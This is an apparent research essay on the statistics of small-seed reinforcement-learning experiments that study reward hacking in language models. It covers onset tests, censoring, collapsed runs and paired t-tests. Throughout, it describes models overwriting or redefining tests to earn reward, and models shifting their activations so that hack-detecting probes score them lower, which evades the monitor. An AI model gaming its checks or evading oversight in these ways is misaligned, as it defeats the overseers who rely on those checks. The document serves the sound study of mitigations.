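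The chi-squared calculation is inaccurate here because it treats the difference as if it could take any value. With three onsets there are only eight possible values, and the permutation test can give only four two-sided p-values (0.167, 0.444, 0.722 and 1). Rappoport and Shamir (2019), in *Inaccuracy of the log-rank approximation in cancer data analysis*, warn that p-values from the chi-squared approximation are often inaccurate even in published cancer research. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* uses a permutation test because the approximation fails for groups of very unequal size, especially if one has fewer than five patients. Many training experiments have fewer than five runs in both arms.

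### When timing does help

Onset times become useful when both arms contain hacked runs. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all ten runs hack, but every baseline run does so before any mitigated run. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1, because all five runs in each arm hacked. The permutation log-rank test gives 2/252, or 0.008, because only one of the 252 relabellings puts the five earliest onsets in the baseline arm and only one puts them in the mitigated arm. The chi-squared approximation gives 0.002, which again overstates the evidence.

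Intermediate cases are more realistic. Suppose all five baseline runs hack and two of the five mitigated runs do, while the other three stay clean to the end. Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.167 whatever the timing. The log-rank result depends on where the two mitigated onsets fall among the seven:

| Mitigated onsets | Permutation log-rank p |
|---|---|
| Sixth and seventh | 0.008 |
| Third and fifth | 0.095 |
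| First and second | 0.214 |

If the mitigation prevents hacking in some runs and delays it in others, the log-rank test counts both effects in the mitigation's favor. If the mitigated runs that do hack start unusually early, the evidence for the mitigation is weaker than the number of hacking runs alone would suggest.

A leukaemia trial that Peto and colleagues analyse shows the benefit of using event times. Of 48 patients on the drug busulphan, 40 died, compared with 50 of 54 on radiotherapy. A chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.15. But the patients on busulphan tended to live longer. If the treatments were equally effective, about 52 deaths would have been expected on busulphan and 38 on radiotherapy, given how many patients in each group were still alive at each death. The log-rank test, which compares the observed deaths with these expected numbers, gives a p-value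 of about 0.01. When most patients die, most of the information is in the times of death.

The comparison of easy and hard problems is a similar case, because 16 of the 20 unmonitored runs hacked. If all six easy onsets came after all ten hard ones, the permutation log-rank test would give a p-value of about one in 92,000. With some overlap between the two groups, the p-value could still easily be below 0.001. So the reported p-value is compatible with Fisher's 0.087. But a log-rank p-value would reflect the four clean runs as well as the later onsets, so it would not by itself show that the runs that hacked on easy problems did so later.

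### How much onsets vary

A delay of 70 steps is hard to interpret without knowing how much onsets differ between runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues collected the largest dataset on this question so far, with 325 runs of two small Qwen3 models under 33 recipes, using about 9,000 hours of processor time. Most runs used the same test-overwriting loophole as Wong and colleagues. Onset is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. Deng and colleagues also count a correct solution as a hack if the model's replacement test would let wrong answers through. Wong and colleagues do not, so the onsets in the two studies are not directly comparable.

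They trained the larger model ten times with each of eight recipes. They split each set of ten runs at random into two groups of five, used the median onset of one group to predict the median of the other, and repeated this 100 times. The average error was 23.5%. It was zero for a recipe with a lower learning rate. Among the other seven, it ranged from 9% for one that presented easy problems first to 45% for one that left the most hackable problems until last. So if one arm of five runs has a median onset of 200 steps and another has 250, the gap is about the size of a typical gap between two arms with the same recipe.

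The 23.5% average is somewhat too low because it includes the recipe with an error of zero. Most of that recipe's runs probably never reached the threshold, so both medians equalled the last step. Without this recipe, the average error is 26.9%.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve or hack each problem, and updates those probabilities as training rewards one or the other. After being fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the larger model's results with an average error of 11.3%, less than half the error from using five real runs to predict the other five. Part of this advantage comes from how they scored the predictions. When ten runs are split in half, the median of all ten lies between the medians of the two halves, so a prediction near the overall median will usually be closer to either half than the halves are to each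 other. The simulator's accuracy is still impressive, because it saw no training under the target recipe.

Medical statisticians have long distrusted medians from small samples. In Peto and colleagues' example of 25 hypothetical patients, the median survival was 210 days, but it would have been 630 without two of the early deaths. They advise using medians only when the data are extensive and deaths are frequent around the median. With five runs per arm, plotting every onset and marking the clean runs is more informative than reporting a median.

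### Runs of different lengths

Training runs often end at different times because of crashes, budgets or a decision to stop early. The log-rank test handles this by counting only the runs still in training at each onset. In the earlier example, suppose the mitigated runs had all stopped at step 100. The table of counts would still be three of five against zero of five. But no mitigated runs were left at steps 110 and 150, so only the onset at step 90 provides evidence about the mitigation. The baseline arm then has 0.5 more onsets than expected, with a variance of 0.25, and the p-value is 0.32.

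Shuffling labels is risky here because the arms would differ in run length even if the mitigation had no effect on hacking. *Accurate Computation of Survival Statistics in Genome-Wide Studies* distinguishes the permutation version of the test from a *conditional* version, which treats each onset as a separate draw from the runs still at risk. Researchers running clinical trials usually prefer the conditional version, since a treatment may affect how long patients stay in the trial. With few runs, it is better to calculate its probabilities exactly than to approximate them with the chi-squared curve. It is simpler to train every clean run to the same step, or to ignore everything after the last step of the shortest clean run.

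Unequal run lengths also distort estimates of how many runs hack. Suppose two of ten runs hack before step 200, four stop there without having hacked, and two of the remaining four hack by step 400. The raw share of hacked runs is 40%, which is too low because it counts the four stopped runs as if they would never have hacked. Excluding those four gives four of six, or 67%, which is too high because it ignores their 200 clean steps. The *life table* method multiplies the chances of staying clean in each period. Eight of ten runs stayed clean to step 200, and two of four stayed clean from there to step 400, so the chance of staying clean throughout is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the estimated hacking rate is 60%.

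All of these methods assume that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to its risk of hacking. If researchers stop runs that are starting to look suspicious, the remaining runs will look safer than they are. Peto and colleagues considered the equivalent problem in clinical trials, where patients leave because their treatment is failing. They found no satisfactory correction and advised preventing it instead.

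### When the risk changes during training

The log-rank test is most sensitive when the mitigation reduces the *hazard*, the risk that a run that is still clean starts hacking at a given step, by the same proportion throughout training. This situation is called *proportional hazards*. The related Cox model assumes proportional hazards and estimates the size of the effect. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used the Cox model to relate onset to *exposure*, the number of rewarded exploits per step that the researchers predicted before training. When exposure was about 2.7 times higher, the hazard was about 10.5 times higher, with a 95% interval from 5.1 to 58.8. The interval is wide because the 33 runs produced only 14 onsets.

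Some mitigations probably break this assumption. A monitor might suppress obvious hacks early in training, then become useless once the model learns to evade it. Suppose two of five baseline runs hack at steps 50 and 70 and the other three never do, while three of five mitigated runs hack between steps 250 and 300. Before step 100 the baseline arm has 1.06 more onsets than expected, and afterwards it has 1.30 fewer. These differences nearly cancel, so the log-rank test gives a p-value of 0.82, which doesn't show that the monitor had no effect.

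Peto and colleagues suggest dividing the follow-up into periods and comparing observed with expected numbers in each. The researcher should choose the dividing point before looking at the arms separately, because it is easy to find a period in which one arm happens to do better. Another option is to give some onsets more weight. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, a paper on joint implants, describes Gehan's test, which weights each failure by the number of implants still at risk and so emphasises early failures. In the monitor example, this weighting changes the sign of the total, so the monitor looks slightly helpful instead of slightly harmful. Neither result is close to significant, but with more runs the choice of weights could decide the conclusion, so researchers should choose them in advance.

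### Delay or prevention

A mitigation that only delays hacking could produce both later onsets and fewer hacked runs at step 400, even if every run might hack with enough training. A log-rank test can't rule this out, because it shows only that hacking was less frequent or later during the steps observed.

Wong and colleagues continued all ten runs on the easier problems for another 400 steps. In every run, the rates of hacking and of correct answers on test problems were almost the same at step 800 as at step 400. They compared these rates rather than new onsets, but a run that began hacking would have shown a large change, so the four runs that had not hacked by step 400 almost certainly did not start later.

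This is fairly good evidence against a simple delay. Suppose easier problems lowered the hazard to a constant level at which 60% of clean runs hack in every 400 steps, as happened in the first 400. Each of the four clean runs would have a 40% chance of staying clean to step 800, and all four would stay clean only 2.6% of the time. The risk seems to have fallen as training went on, but four runs are too few to show that it fell to zero. If each had a 50% chance of hacking in the extra steps, all four would still stay clean about 6% of the time. Peto and colleagues warn against taking the flat stretch that often ends a survival curve as a cure unless many patients are still under observation.

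The learning rate is another possible explanation. It followed a cosine schedule over the original 400 steps, falling towards zero by the end, and a model whose weights are barely changing is unlikely to learn a new behaviour. If the extra steps also used a low learning rate, they were a weak test of whether hacking would eventually appear. Wong and colleagues extended only the easy runs, for budget reasons, so clean runs in their other conditions might have started hacking with more training.

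GRPO's credit assignment suggests that easier problems could have either effect. A successful hack gets more reinforcement when most other answers to the same problem fail, about twice as much at a success rate of 20% as at 49%. That alone would slow hacking on easier problems. But the model also learns to solve more problems as it trains, and hacking a problem it can already solve gains almost nothing. If the model gets good enough before it discovers the hack, it may have little left to gain from hacking.

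In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, training on easy problems may have eliminated some exploits. The judges accepted 61% to 67% of the model's early answers on easy problems. An exploit that fooled the judge less often than that would earn less than the average answer, so training would tend to make it less common. On hard problems, where the judges accepted only about a fifth of answers, the same exploit could earn more than average and become more common. This mechanism would prevent some exploits rather than delay them, although the runs lasted only 300 steps.

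Fixing a single loophole can have the opposite result. In two other runs from the same study, the researchers blocked the exploit that the model had found first in an earlier run. The model found another exploit, and onset came only 10 and 20 steps later. A count of hacked runs would show no benefit, while an onset test with enough runs might show a statistically significant delay. Both results would be accurate, but a laboratory planning to train for hundreds more steps would care mainly about the count.

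The order of the problems matters as well as their difficulty. Deng and colleagues found that hacking started earlier when easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. They suggest this is because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where few correct answers compete with the hacks. This is consistent with the finding that easier problems help, because Wong and colleagues replaced hard problems with easier ones, while Deng and colleagues only rearranged them. But a team that moved the easy problems to the front for the same protection could make hacking start sooner.

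A run with no hacking can also become more vulnerable without any visible sign. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, a probe with a low threshold penalised about 60% of answers at first, and the model never hacked in 400 steps. Meanwhile, the model's internal activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, and the share of known hacks the probe caught fell from 89% to 48%. If the model had discovered the hack at step 500, the probe would have been much less likely to stop it. An onset analysis would record this run as censored at step 400, the same as a run whose monitor still worked.

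Even a mitigation that only delays hacking can be valuable, because a laboratory that plans to stop at a fixed step could finish training before hacking takes over. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four new problem orders, and in real training onset came 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orders. Just before onset, the models trained with the new orders also solved slightly more problems honestly. The median onset is too late a stopping point, since half of the runs would hack before it. Deng and colleagues therefore also predict the step by which 20% of runs will have hacked, which is a safer limit on training length.

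## Runs that collapse: ten seeds with three possible endings

So far we have counted every run as either hacked or clean, but a run can also collapse, meaning the model neither hacks nor solves problems. An appendix to *hacktrace* lists how 20 runs ended, ten trained with a penalty for suspected hacks and ten without. Three of the 20 collapsed, and whether the penalty appears to work depends largely on how we count those three.

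The runs trained Qwen3.5-4B for 120 steps on short Python exercises. Each prompt shows one test and hides the rest. The model earns 1 point for passing the visible test, minus a small penalty for long code. A program that just returns the expected answer therefore earns the point, and may score higher than an honest solution because it is shorter.

The penalty came from a *self-report probe*. After each answer, the training code appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the reply "Yes", and a classifier used the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that the answer was a hack. The penalty was ten times that probability, so a 10% estimate was enough to cancel the reward for a pass. *hacktrace* also proposes its own monitor, which reads activations while the model is writing, but this experiment didn't use it.

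The researchers tested each final model on 60 other exercises. A run counts as collapsed if the model passes the visible test on fewer than 5% of them. A run counts as hacking if the model's pass rate on the visible test is more than 30 percentage points higher than the share of exercises on which it passes every test. Any other run counts as honest.

| | Hacked | Collapsed | Honest | Exercises solved (mean) |
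|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1.2% |
| Penalty | 2 | 1 | 7 | 28.5% |

### Three p-values from the same runs

An analyst could reduce this table to two columns in at least three ways:

| Outcome | No penalty | Penalty | Fisher's two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.070 |
| Honest | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.020 |
| Hacked, without collapsed runs | 7 of 8 | 2 of 9 | 0.015 |

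The first row compares how often each recipe produces a model that hacks, so a collapsed run counts the same as an honest one. The second compares how often each recipe produces a model that works honestly, so a collapsed run counts as a failure. The third compares hacking only among the runs that survived training.

The second p-value is lower than the first because two of the three collapses happened without the penalty, and counting them as clean makes the unpenalised recipe look better than it was. The third is lower still, even though it uses fewer runs, because dropping those two collapses raises the unpenalised hacking rate from 70% to 88%. Because the arms are now unequal in size, the definition of "two-sided" matters again, and doubling the one-sided value gives 0.024 instead of 0.015.

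The results also depend on the test. Boschloo's test gives p-values of 0.041 for hacking and 0.008 for honest endings, so a team that had planned to use it would call both results significant. Both arms used seeds 0 to 9, and a test that pairs runs by seed gives 0.125 and 0.031. The evidence is stronger for honest endings whichever test the analyst uses.

Fisher's test also extends to all three columns, giving a p-value of 0.022. This avoids merging columns, but it only tests whether the distribution of endings differs between conditions. A penalty that turned every hacked run into a collapsed one would easily produce a small p-value too.

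### Runs near a threshold

The only honest run without the penalty nearly collapsed. It passed the visible test on five of the 60 exercises and solved none of them. If it had passed on only two, it would have counted as collapsed, and the honest runs would have numbered zero of ten without the penalty and seven of ten with it (p = 0.003).

*Countdown-Code* defines the hacking rate differently. It divides the number of confirmed hacks by the number of answers that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails every visible test would otherwise appear to have a hacking rate of zero. All five of this run's passing answers failed a hidden test, so its rate could be as high as 100%. A fully collapsed run would have no passing answers and therefore no rate, which is reasonable because it provides no evidence about hacking.

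*Countdown-Code* also warns that failing hidden tests does not prove that an answer was a hack, since ordinary bugs can cause the same failures. One of the two penalised runs counted as hacking is therefore doubtful. It passed the visible test on 68% of exercises and every test on 35%, a gap of 33 points. With a threshold of 35 points, it would have counted as honest, and the p-value for hacking would have been 0.020. With a threshold of 20 points, a third penalised run would have counted as hacking, and the p-value would have been 0.18.

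### Dropping runs after training

Dropping collapsed runs as failed experiments can make a harmful mitigation look good. Suppose that without a mitigation, seven of ten seeds lead to hacking and three lead to honest models. A penalty doesn't change the three honest runs but makes six of the other seven collapse. Among the surviving runs, hacking falls from 70% to 25%. Counting the collapsed runs as clean makes the penalty look even better, because hacking then falls from seven runs to one, with a p-value of 0.020. But both conditions produce three honest models, so the penalty has achieved nothing useful.

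The two arms are comparable at the start because they differ only in the mitigation and chance. Excluding runs because of something that happened later can remove different kinds of runs from each arm. In this example, it removes most of the hacking-prone runs from one arm and none from the other.

An exclusion rule based on what happened before the mitigation began doesn't have this problem. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) first fine-tunes models to misbehave, then studies how a second stage of training changes that behaviour. It excludes runs in which the first stage didn't produce misbehaviour. The second stage couldn't have affected which runs were excluded, so the exclusion doesn't bias the comparison, although the results apply only to models that had learned to misbehave. Similarly, a team that switches on a penalty at step 50 could safely drop every run that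 collapsed before then, as long as it applied the same rule to both arms.

An analyst can at least check how much runs that collapse later could affect the result. In the *hacktrace* table, the best case for the penalty assumes that, had they not collapsed, both unpenalised runs would have hacked and the penalised one would have been honest. Hacking then occurs in nine of ten unpenalised runs and two of ten penalised runs, with a p-value of 0.005. The opposite assumptions give seven of ten and three of ten, with a p-value of 0.18, so three unknown runs out of 20 are enough to change the conclusion about hacking.

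### Collapse as a competing event

Statisticians call an event like collapse a *competing event* because it prevents the event of interest, here hacking, from happening. A model that writes only blank lines can't hack while it stays that way. A clean run that stops at step 400 is censored instead, because it might have hacked later.

Suppose four of ten runs collapse at step 50. Of the other six, three hack at step 100 and three never hack. The *cumulative incidence*, which is the share of all runs that have hacked by a given step, is 30% by the end. If the analyst treats the collapsed runs as censored, the life table method uses only the six runs still at risk at step 100 and estimates a hacking rate of 50%. This is an estimate of how many runs would hack if none could collapse, assuming the collapsed runs were otherwise typical. They probably aren't typical if the same pressure from a penalty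 causes both the collapse and the drop in hacking.

A log-rank test has the same limitation if it removes runs when they collapse. It then compares the *cause-specific hazard*, which is the risk of hacking among runs that are still working. A mitigation can lower that hazard and still produce fewer honest models.

Exploits can also compete with each other, which is why *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used a cause-specific Cox model. Its models could use any of 14 exploits, and the first to take over often kept the rest from doing so. On hard problems, ten exploits had enough exposure to take over but didn't, and for nine of them, an exploit with higher exposure took over in the same run. A team that counts only one exploit could therefore mistake a drop caused by another exploit for an effect of its mitigation.

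A collapsed run can recover. In a longer *hacktrace* experiment, one model wrote no code for any of 60 test problems at step 120, but passed the visible test honestly on 17% of them at step 240. The rule for assigning endings therefore needs to include the step at which it applies.

### How a penalty can cause collapse

Wong and colleagues explain how penalties can lead to collapse. When a monitor penalises most answers to a problem, even a useless answer that escapes the penalty scores above average, so GRPO reinforces it. One model learned to write functions that returned their input, which solved nothing but compiled, earning 0.45 points, almost the full 0.5 for valid code. Other models printed "Hello, world!", filled the page with blank lines or wrote gibberish. At the heaviest weight, the average penalty was close to the 3 points for a correct solution, so avoiding the penalty mattered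 about as much as solving the problem.

Wong and colleagues count degenerated runs as hacked because they regard the behaviour as a way of evading the monitor. When the monitor was a probe, the models' activations had shifted strongly in the direction that lowers the probe's score. The rule matters most under the heaviest penalty, where four of ten runs degenerated. If the other six were clean, counting the four as hacked gives a p-value of 0.011 against a baseline in which all ten runs hacked, and counting them as clean gives 0.00001.

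Treating collapse as a failure is the safer choice, but labeling it "hacked" isn't always accurate. Two of the study's 12 degenerated runs had a reward that gave partial credit for each test passed, and one of those had no loophole to exploit. A separate column for collapsed runs would help both readers who want to know about the loophole and readers who want a working model.

The longer *hacktrace* experiment shows that a count of hacked runs can miss large differences between conditions. It compared the self-report penalty with a penalty from the paper's own monitor, using ten seeds each and a larger model, Qwen3-8B. By step 360, no test answer in either arm was a successful hack. But models trained with the self-report penalty left the solution file empty on 90% of attempts and passed honestly on 2%, compared with 22% honest passes under the monitor penalty. Seven of the ten self-report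 runs passed no visible tests, compared with one of the ten monitor runs. That monitor run shares its seed with one of the seven, so a test that pairs runs by seed gives a p-value of 0.031.

The runs probably collapsed because the penalty on honest code was larger than the reward for passing. Late in the first 120 steps, the probe gave only 2.9% of passing honest answers a hack probability of 50% or more, but the average probability was about 20%. The penalty was ten times the probability, so it averaged 1.99 points for these answers, while a pass earned only 1. With a probe trained on more complete labels, the models still passed honestly on about 26% of attempts between steps 260 and 360. The average share of empty solutions rose from 41% at step 120 to 74% at step 240, so a study that stopped at step 120 would have missed most of the collapse. The ten penalised runs in the first table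 also stopped at step 120, so some of the seven honest ones might have collapsed later.

Mitigations that don't use a monitor can have the same effect. *Countdown-Code* tested several on one model, and all of them kept hacking below 20%, so they look similar by hacking rate alone. But a strict instruction not to modify the tests also reduced the share of puzzles solved to zero, while a milder instruction left it near 40% and removing hacked examples from the earlier fine-tuning data gave about 78%.

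### Too little training to hack

A model can also avoid hacking because it hasn't yet learned to do anything. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* discusses this possibility more openly than most papers do. MONA is a training method that rewards an agent for actions that a far-sighted overseer approves of, while preventing the agent from planning many steps ahead. In the test environment, a small grid world, the agent should put an object in a box in view of a camera. It can hack by blocking the camera and scoring twice.

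In reference runs of about a million steps, ordinary reinforcement learning hacked 91.5% of the time, while MONA with a perfect overseer never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The new study used a learned overseer instead and trained for 768 to 3,072 steps. Its best run also never hacked, but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

The paper interprets this as too little learning and warns that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack". The reference runs had roughly 650 times as much training as the best new run, so their hacking rate is a poor baseline for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning stopped at the same 1,536 steps would be fairer. If it didn't hack either, the new run's lack of hacking would not be evidence about the learned overseer. Most configurations also had only one seed, and the quoted run was the best of a sweep, so even its 11.9%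 is probably somewhat optimistic.

More seeds would not fix this. A hundred short runs without hacking would show that hacking doesn't occur in short runs, but not whether the overseer prevents it in a capable agent.

### Reporting all the endings

The team can avoid most of these problems by writing down its outcome before training. The plan should define each ending, including the thresholds and the step at which they apply, and name one main comparison. For a laboratory choosing a training recipe, the best main comparison is usually the share of runs that end honest, because runs that hack or collapse don't produce a usable model. A team that also wants to test hacking can use Holm's method to correct for making two comparisons. With the *hacktrace* counts and Fisher's test, the comparison of honest endings passes with a p-value of 0.020, below the stricter threshold of 0.025, and the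 hacking comparison then fails with a p-value of 0.070.

The results should include a table of every run that started, with a column for each ending and a reason for any run that stopped early. *hacktrace* also gives each run's test scores, so readers can recalculate the results with other thresholds. With ten runs per arm, such a table takes up half a page.

Task performance should be reported alongside the hacking rate. A model that hacks whenever it can may still be able to program, so *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) measures hacking while the model can overwrite the tests, and programming ability while it cannot. Wong and colleagues also disable the loophole when they measure performance. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests finished models, reports that a more secure environment cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, while task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%. The nearly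 unchanged success rate rules out the explanation that exploits fell because the models stopped doing the tasks.

In the *hacktrace* table, task performance separates the arms better than any count of endings. Nine of the ten penalised runs solved more exercises than every unpenalised run, and a permutation test on the ranks gives a p-value of about 0.0006. The scores contain more information than the endings because they don't depend on a threshold. But they can't replace the hacking count, because one of those nine runs solved only four exercises but passed the visible test on 55.

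## Three matched seeds per arm, with hacking measured as a rate

The share of a run's answers that are hacks can be measured without a threshold, so it can provide more information than a yes-or-no result for the run. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such shares in an experiment with only three runs per arm. They used the same coding problems, model and loophole as Wong and colleagues to study how a laboratory should allocate a limited number of expensive checks. The ordinary check accepts any answer that passes the model's own version of run_tests(). A stronger check runs the real tests, but the budget covered only about a third of the answers that passed the ordinary check. Hacks caught by the stronger check scored −2.5 points instead of 3.5.

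The two arms differed only in which answers got the stronger check. At each step, the *low-pass* arm went through the problems from fewest passing answers to most, checking every passing answer to each until the budget ran out. The *random* arm did the same but took the problems in random order.

The order matters because GRPO reinforces an uncaught hack most when few other answers to the same problem pass. If k of the 16 answers to a problem pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of √(15(16 − k)/(16k)), which is 3.75 for a single pass but only 0.56 when twelve answers pass. With random checks, a hack that has a one-third chance of being caught still averages about 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure that compiles.

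Li and colleagues trained both arms with the same three seeds. Runs with the same seed saw the same problems at each step. All six runs started from one checkpoint and trained for 40 more steps. The checkpoint was saved at step 80 of an earlier run without checks, when 24.2% of answers were hacks. Before the six runs started, the researchers recorded the arms, the main measure and the decision rule in a dated log.

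| Seed | Late hacking, random | Late hacking, low-pass | Difference in average hacking rate, in points (95% bootstrap interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 0.1% | −30.9 (−33.2 to −28.6) |
| 2 | 51.7% | 0.0% | −41.5 (−44.0 to −39.2) |
| 3 | 45.0% | 0.2% | −36.4 (−38.6 to −34.2) |

Late hacking is the rate over the last ten steps, and the last column covers all 40 steps. The low-pass arm used only 53% as many checks, because the budget shrinks as fewer hacks pass. It also hadn't collapsed, since it solved 34% to 42% of problems late in training, about the same as the random arm.

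### The result as a count

Counted by run, this result is three hacked runs out of three in one arm and zero out of three in the other. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with three runs per arm.

Since the runs are matched, we can also use a *sign test*, which uses only which arm hacked more in each pair. All three pairs agree, so the p-value is 0.25, as in the matched comparison from *Probe with Participation Trophies*. Another test in that paper also uses the sizes of the differences, but it can't give a lower p-value with three pairs. It adds up the differences and compares the total with the totals from every possible reversal of their signs. Three pairs have only eight sign patterns, and the two most extreme make up a quarter of them. A two-sided test of either kind needs at least six pairs to get a p-value below 0.05.

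The count of three hacking seeds against zero depends on a threshold. Under Wong and colleagues' rule, the random arm's first seed would count as clean, because 36.3% of its late answers were hacks and 43.4% were correct. The count would then be two of three against zero of three, with a Fisher p-value of 0.40 and a sign-test p-value of 0.50. That first seed's hacking rate was still several hundred times the rate in its low-pass partner.

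In a third arm, Li and colleagues used the same seeds, penalty and expected budget but checked individual passing answers at random. Late hacking in those runs was 46% to 56%. Each seed therefore has three runs, and only the low-pass run stopped hacking. If the method of choosing answers made no difference, the one clean run would be the low-pass run in all three seeds with probability (⅓)³, or 0.037. Doubling this for a two-sided exact test gives 0.074, which is much stronger evidence than 0.25 and still assumes nothing about how hacking rates are distributed.

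### The t-test on the differences

Li and colleagues instead used a *t-test*, which compares the average difference with how much the differences vary between seeds. The three differences in average hacking rate have a mean of −36.27 points. They deviate from it by 5.38, 5.26 and 0.12 points. The standard deviation is therefore

√((5.38² + 5.26² + 0.12²)/2) = 5.32

Dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 3.07, and the test statistic is

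t = −36.27/3.07 = −11.8

Three pairs give two degrees of freedom, written t(2), because the three deviations from the mean must add up to zero, so only two can vary freely. With two degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is 1 − |t|/√(t² + 2), which is 0.007 here. The 95% confidence interval for the average reduction runs from 23 to 49 points.

The same three pairs therefore give a p-value of 0.25 with the sign test and 0.007 with the t-test. The sign test uses only the direction of the differences, which is the same in all three pairs. The t-test also uses their sizes, which are close together and far from zero. To calculate a p-value from those sizes, it assumes that differences between matched runs follow a normal distribution. If they do and the true mean is zero, three differences would rarely be this close together and this far from zero.

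### Three values cannot check the assumption

In the 1950s, the psychologist Sidney Siegel argued that researchers should not use t-tests on samples of six or fewer unless they knew the exact form of the distribution. De Winter (2013), who cites Siegel in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, was more optimistic after simulating 100,000 tests for each of many situations. When there was no true effect, tests on three normally distributed values gave false positives 5.0% of the time, as intended, but the rate rose to 15.3% when the three values came from a strongly skewed distribution.

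The 15.3% probably overstates the risk for matched runs. If a mitigation does nothing, the two runs in a pair are interchangeable, so their difference is as likely to be +20 as −20. The distribution of these differences is therefore symmetric, even if the hacking rates are skewed.

But a symmetric distribution can still be far from normal, and hacking rates often have two peaks, because a run tends to hack either a lot or hardly at all. Suppose the choice of checks makes no difference and each run independently has an even chance of ending near 0% or near 45%. In a quarter of pairs only the random run hacks, and in another quarter only the low-pass run does. The probability that all three pairs show a large difference in the same direction is then 2 × (¼)³, or 0.031. When they do, the differences are similar in size, so the t-test gives a very low p-value. Results like the observed one would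 therefore occur up to about 3% of the time, not 0.7%.

The sign test's p-value of 0.25 allows for an even worse case, in which exactly one run of every pair hacks. It is hard to see why a shared seed would make two runs have opposite outcomes, so 0.25 is too pessimistic here. A p-value of a few percent seems to summarize these three pairs more fairly than 0.25 or 0.007.

More runs could show whether the rates have two peaks, but it takes quite a few. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), outcomes fell into two groups across seeds, but a test for a second peak gave a p-value of 0.38 with five seeds, and the second group became visible only with the tenth.

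The assumption is easier to accept for some other measures. *PolicyLong* (2026) compared two ways of building training data for long documents, also with three matched seeds, and reported t(2) = 15.1 and a p-value of about 0.004. Its outcome was an average score over many test tasks, and that average varied by less than 0.2 points between seeds within each arm. The distribution of such averages across seeds usually has one peak, although three seeds can't confirm that either.

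### When the differences agree but the t-test does not

In another comparison, Li and colleagues applied the stronger check to every passing answer and varied only the reward for a caught hack. It was 0.5 in one arm, the same as for an ordinary failure, and −2.5 in the other. If the only passing answers to a problem are hacks and all earn 0.5, every answer has the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. At −2.5, the hacks score below the honest failures, so training makes hacks less likely.

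The researchers measured the share of late answers that defined their own run_tests(), including answers that also solved the problem. The rate was higher with the milder reward in all three seeds, by 42.9, 1.8 and 15.1 points. The sign test again gives a p-value of 0.25. The differences have a mean of 19.9 points and a standard deviation of 21.0, so a paired t-test gives a t of only 1.65 and a p-value of 0.242.

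The t-test can give a higher p-value when a mitigation works unusually well in one seed, because an outlying difference raises the standard deviation more than it raises the mean. If the largest difference had been 15.1 instead of 42.9, the average benefit would have been about half as large, but the p-value would have fallen to 0.14.

The normal distribution also fits these data badly. With the harsher penalty, at most 0.12% of late answers defined their own tests, so the milder reward could hardly have done better. Yet the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −32 to +72 points. The harsher penalty probably helps, given the mechanism and the near-zero rates in all three seeds, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

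Counting hacked runs would have missed this difference. Even with the milder reward, hacks never outnumbered correct answers in the last ten steps, so zero of three runs in each arm count as hacked under Wong and colleagues' rule.

### The narrow intervals describe one pair of runs

The bootstrap intervals in the first table extend only about 2 points either way. Li and colleagues computed them by treating each problem at each step as a unit, which gives 640 units per pair of runs (16 problems at each of 40 steps). They drew 640 units at random with replacement, recalculated the difference in hacking, and repeated this 4,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

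This resampling shows how much the difference would change if the same two runs had used a slightly different sample of problems and steps. It can't show how the difference would change with another seed, because every resample comes from the same two runs. The three intervals in the table don't overlap, which would be very surprising if they described the uncertainty about one common effect.

The standard error within a pair is about 1.2 points, while the three differences have a standard deviation of 5.3 points across seeds. Noise within the runs therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variance between the differences, and the rest comes from variation between training runs. Averaging the three pairs and using only the within-pair errors would give a margin of 1.3 points, about a tenth of the t-test's 13 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a smaller gap for a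 language model retrained with different seeds. Variation between those training runs was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote.

The two random arms show how misleading the narrow bootstrap intervals can be. Compared with the runs that checked whole problems, the runs that checked individual answers hacked 10.4 points more in the first seed, 1.2 points less in the second, and 4.1 points more in the third. All three intervals exclude zero, so a single seed could have suggested a clear effect in either direction, as in *Why2Speak*. The t-test across all three seeds gives a p-value of 0.32.

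### When matching seeds helps

Matching helps if a seed that produces a lot of hacking in one arm also tends to do so in the other. Subtracting one run from its partner then cancels the part they share. If the arms have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, and ρ is the correlation between matched runs, the average difference over n pairs has variance

(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)/n

With no correlation, this is the same as for unmatched runs. With a negative correlation, it is larger.

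Matching seeds can make an estimate much more precise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained agents in a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income, using 22 shared seeds. Correlations between matched runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for national output and wealth inequality. In one comparison, the estimated effect on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was −0.039, with a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis used the matching and −0.097 to 0.018 when it did not. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which kind of tax policy the government agent learned, and that the basic income only adjusted that policy.

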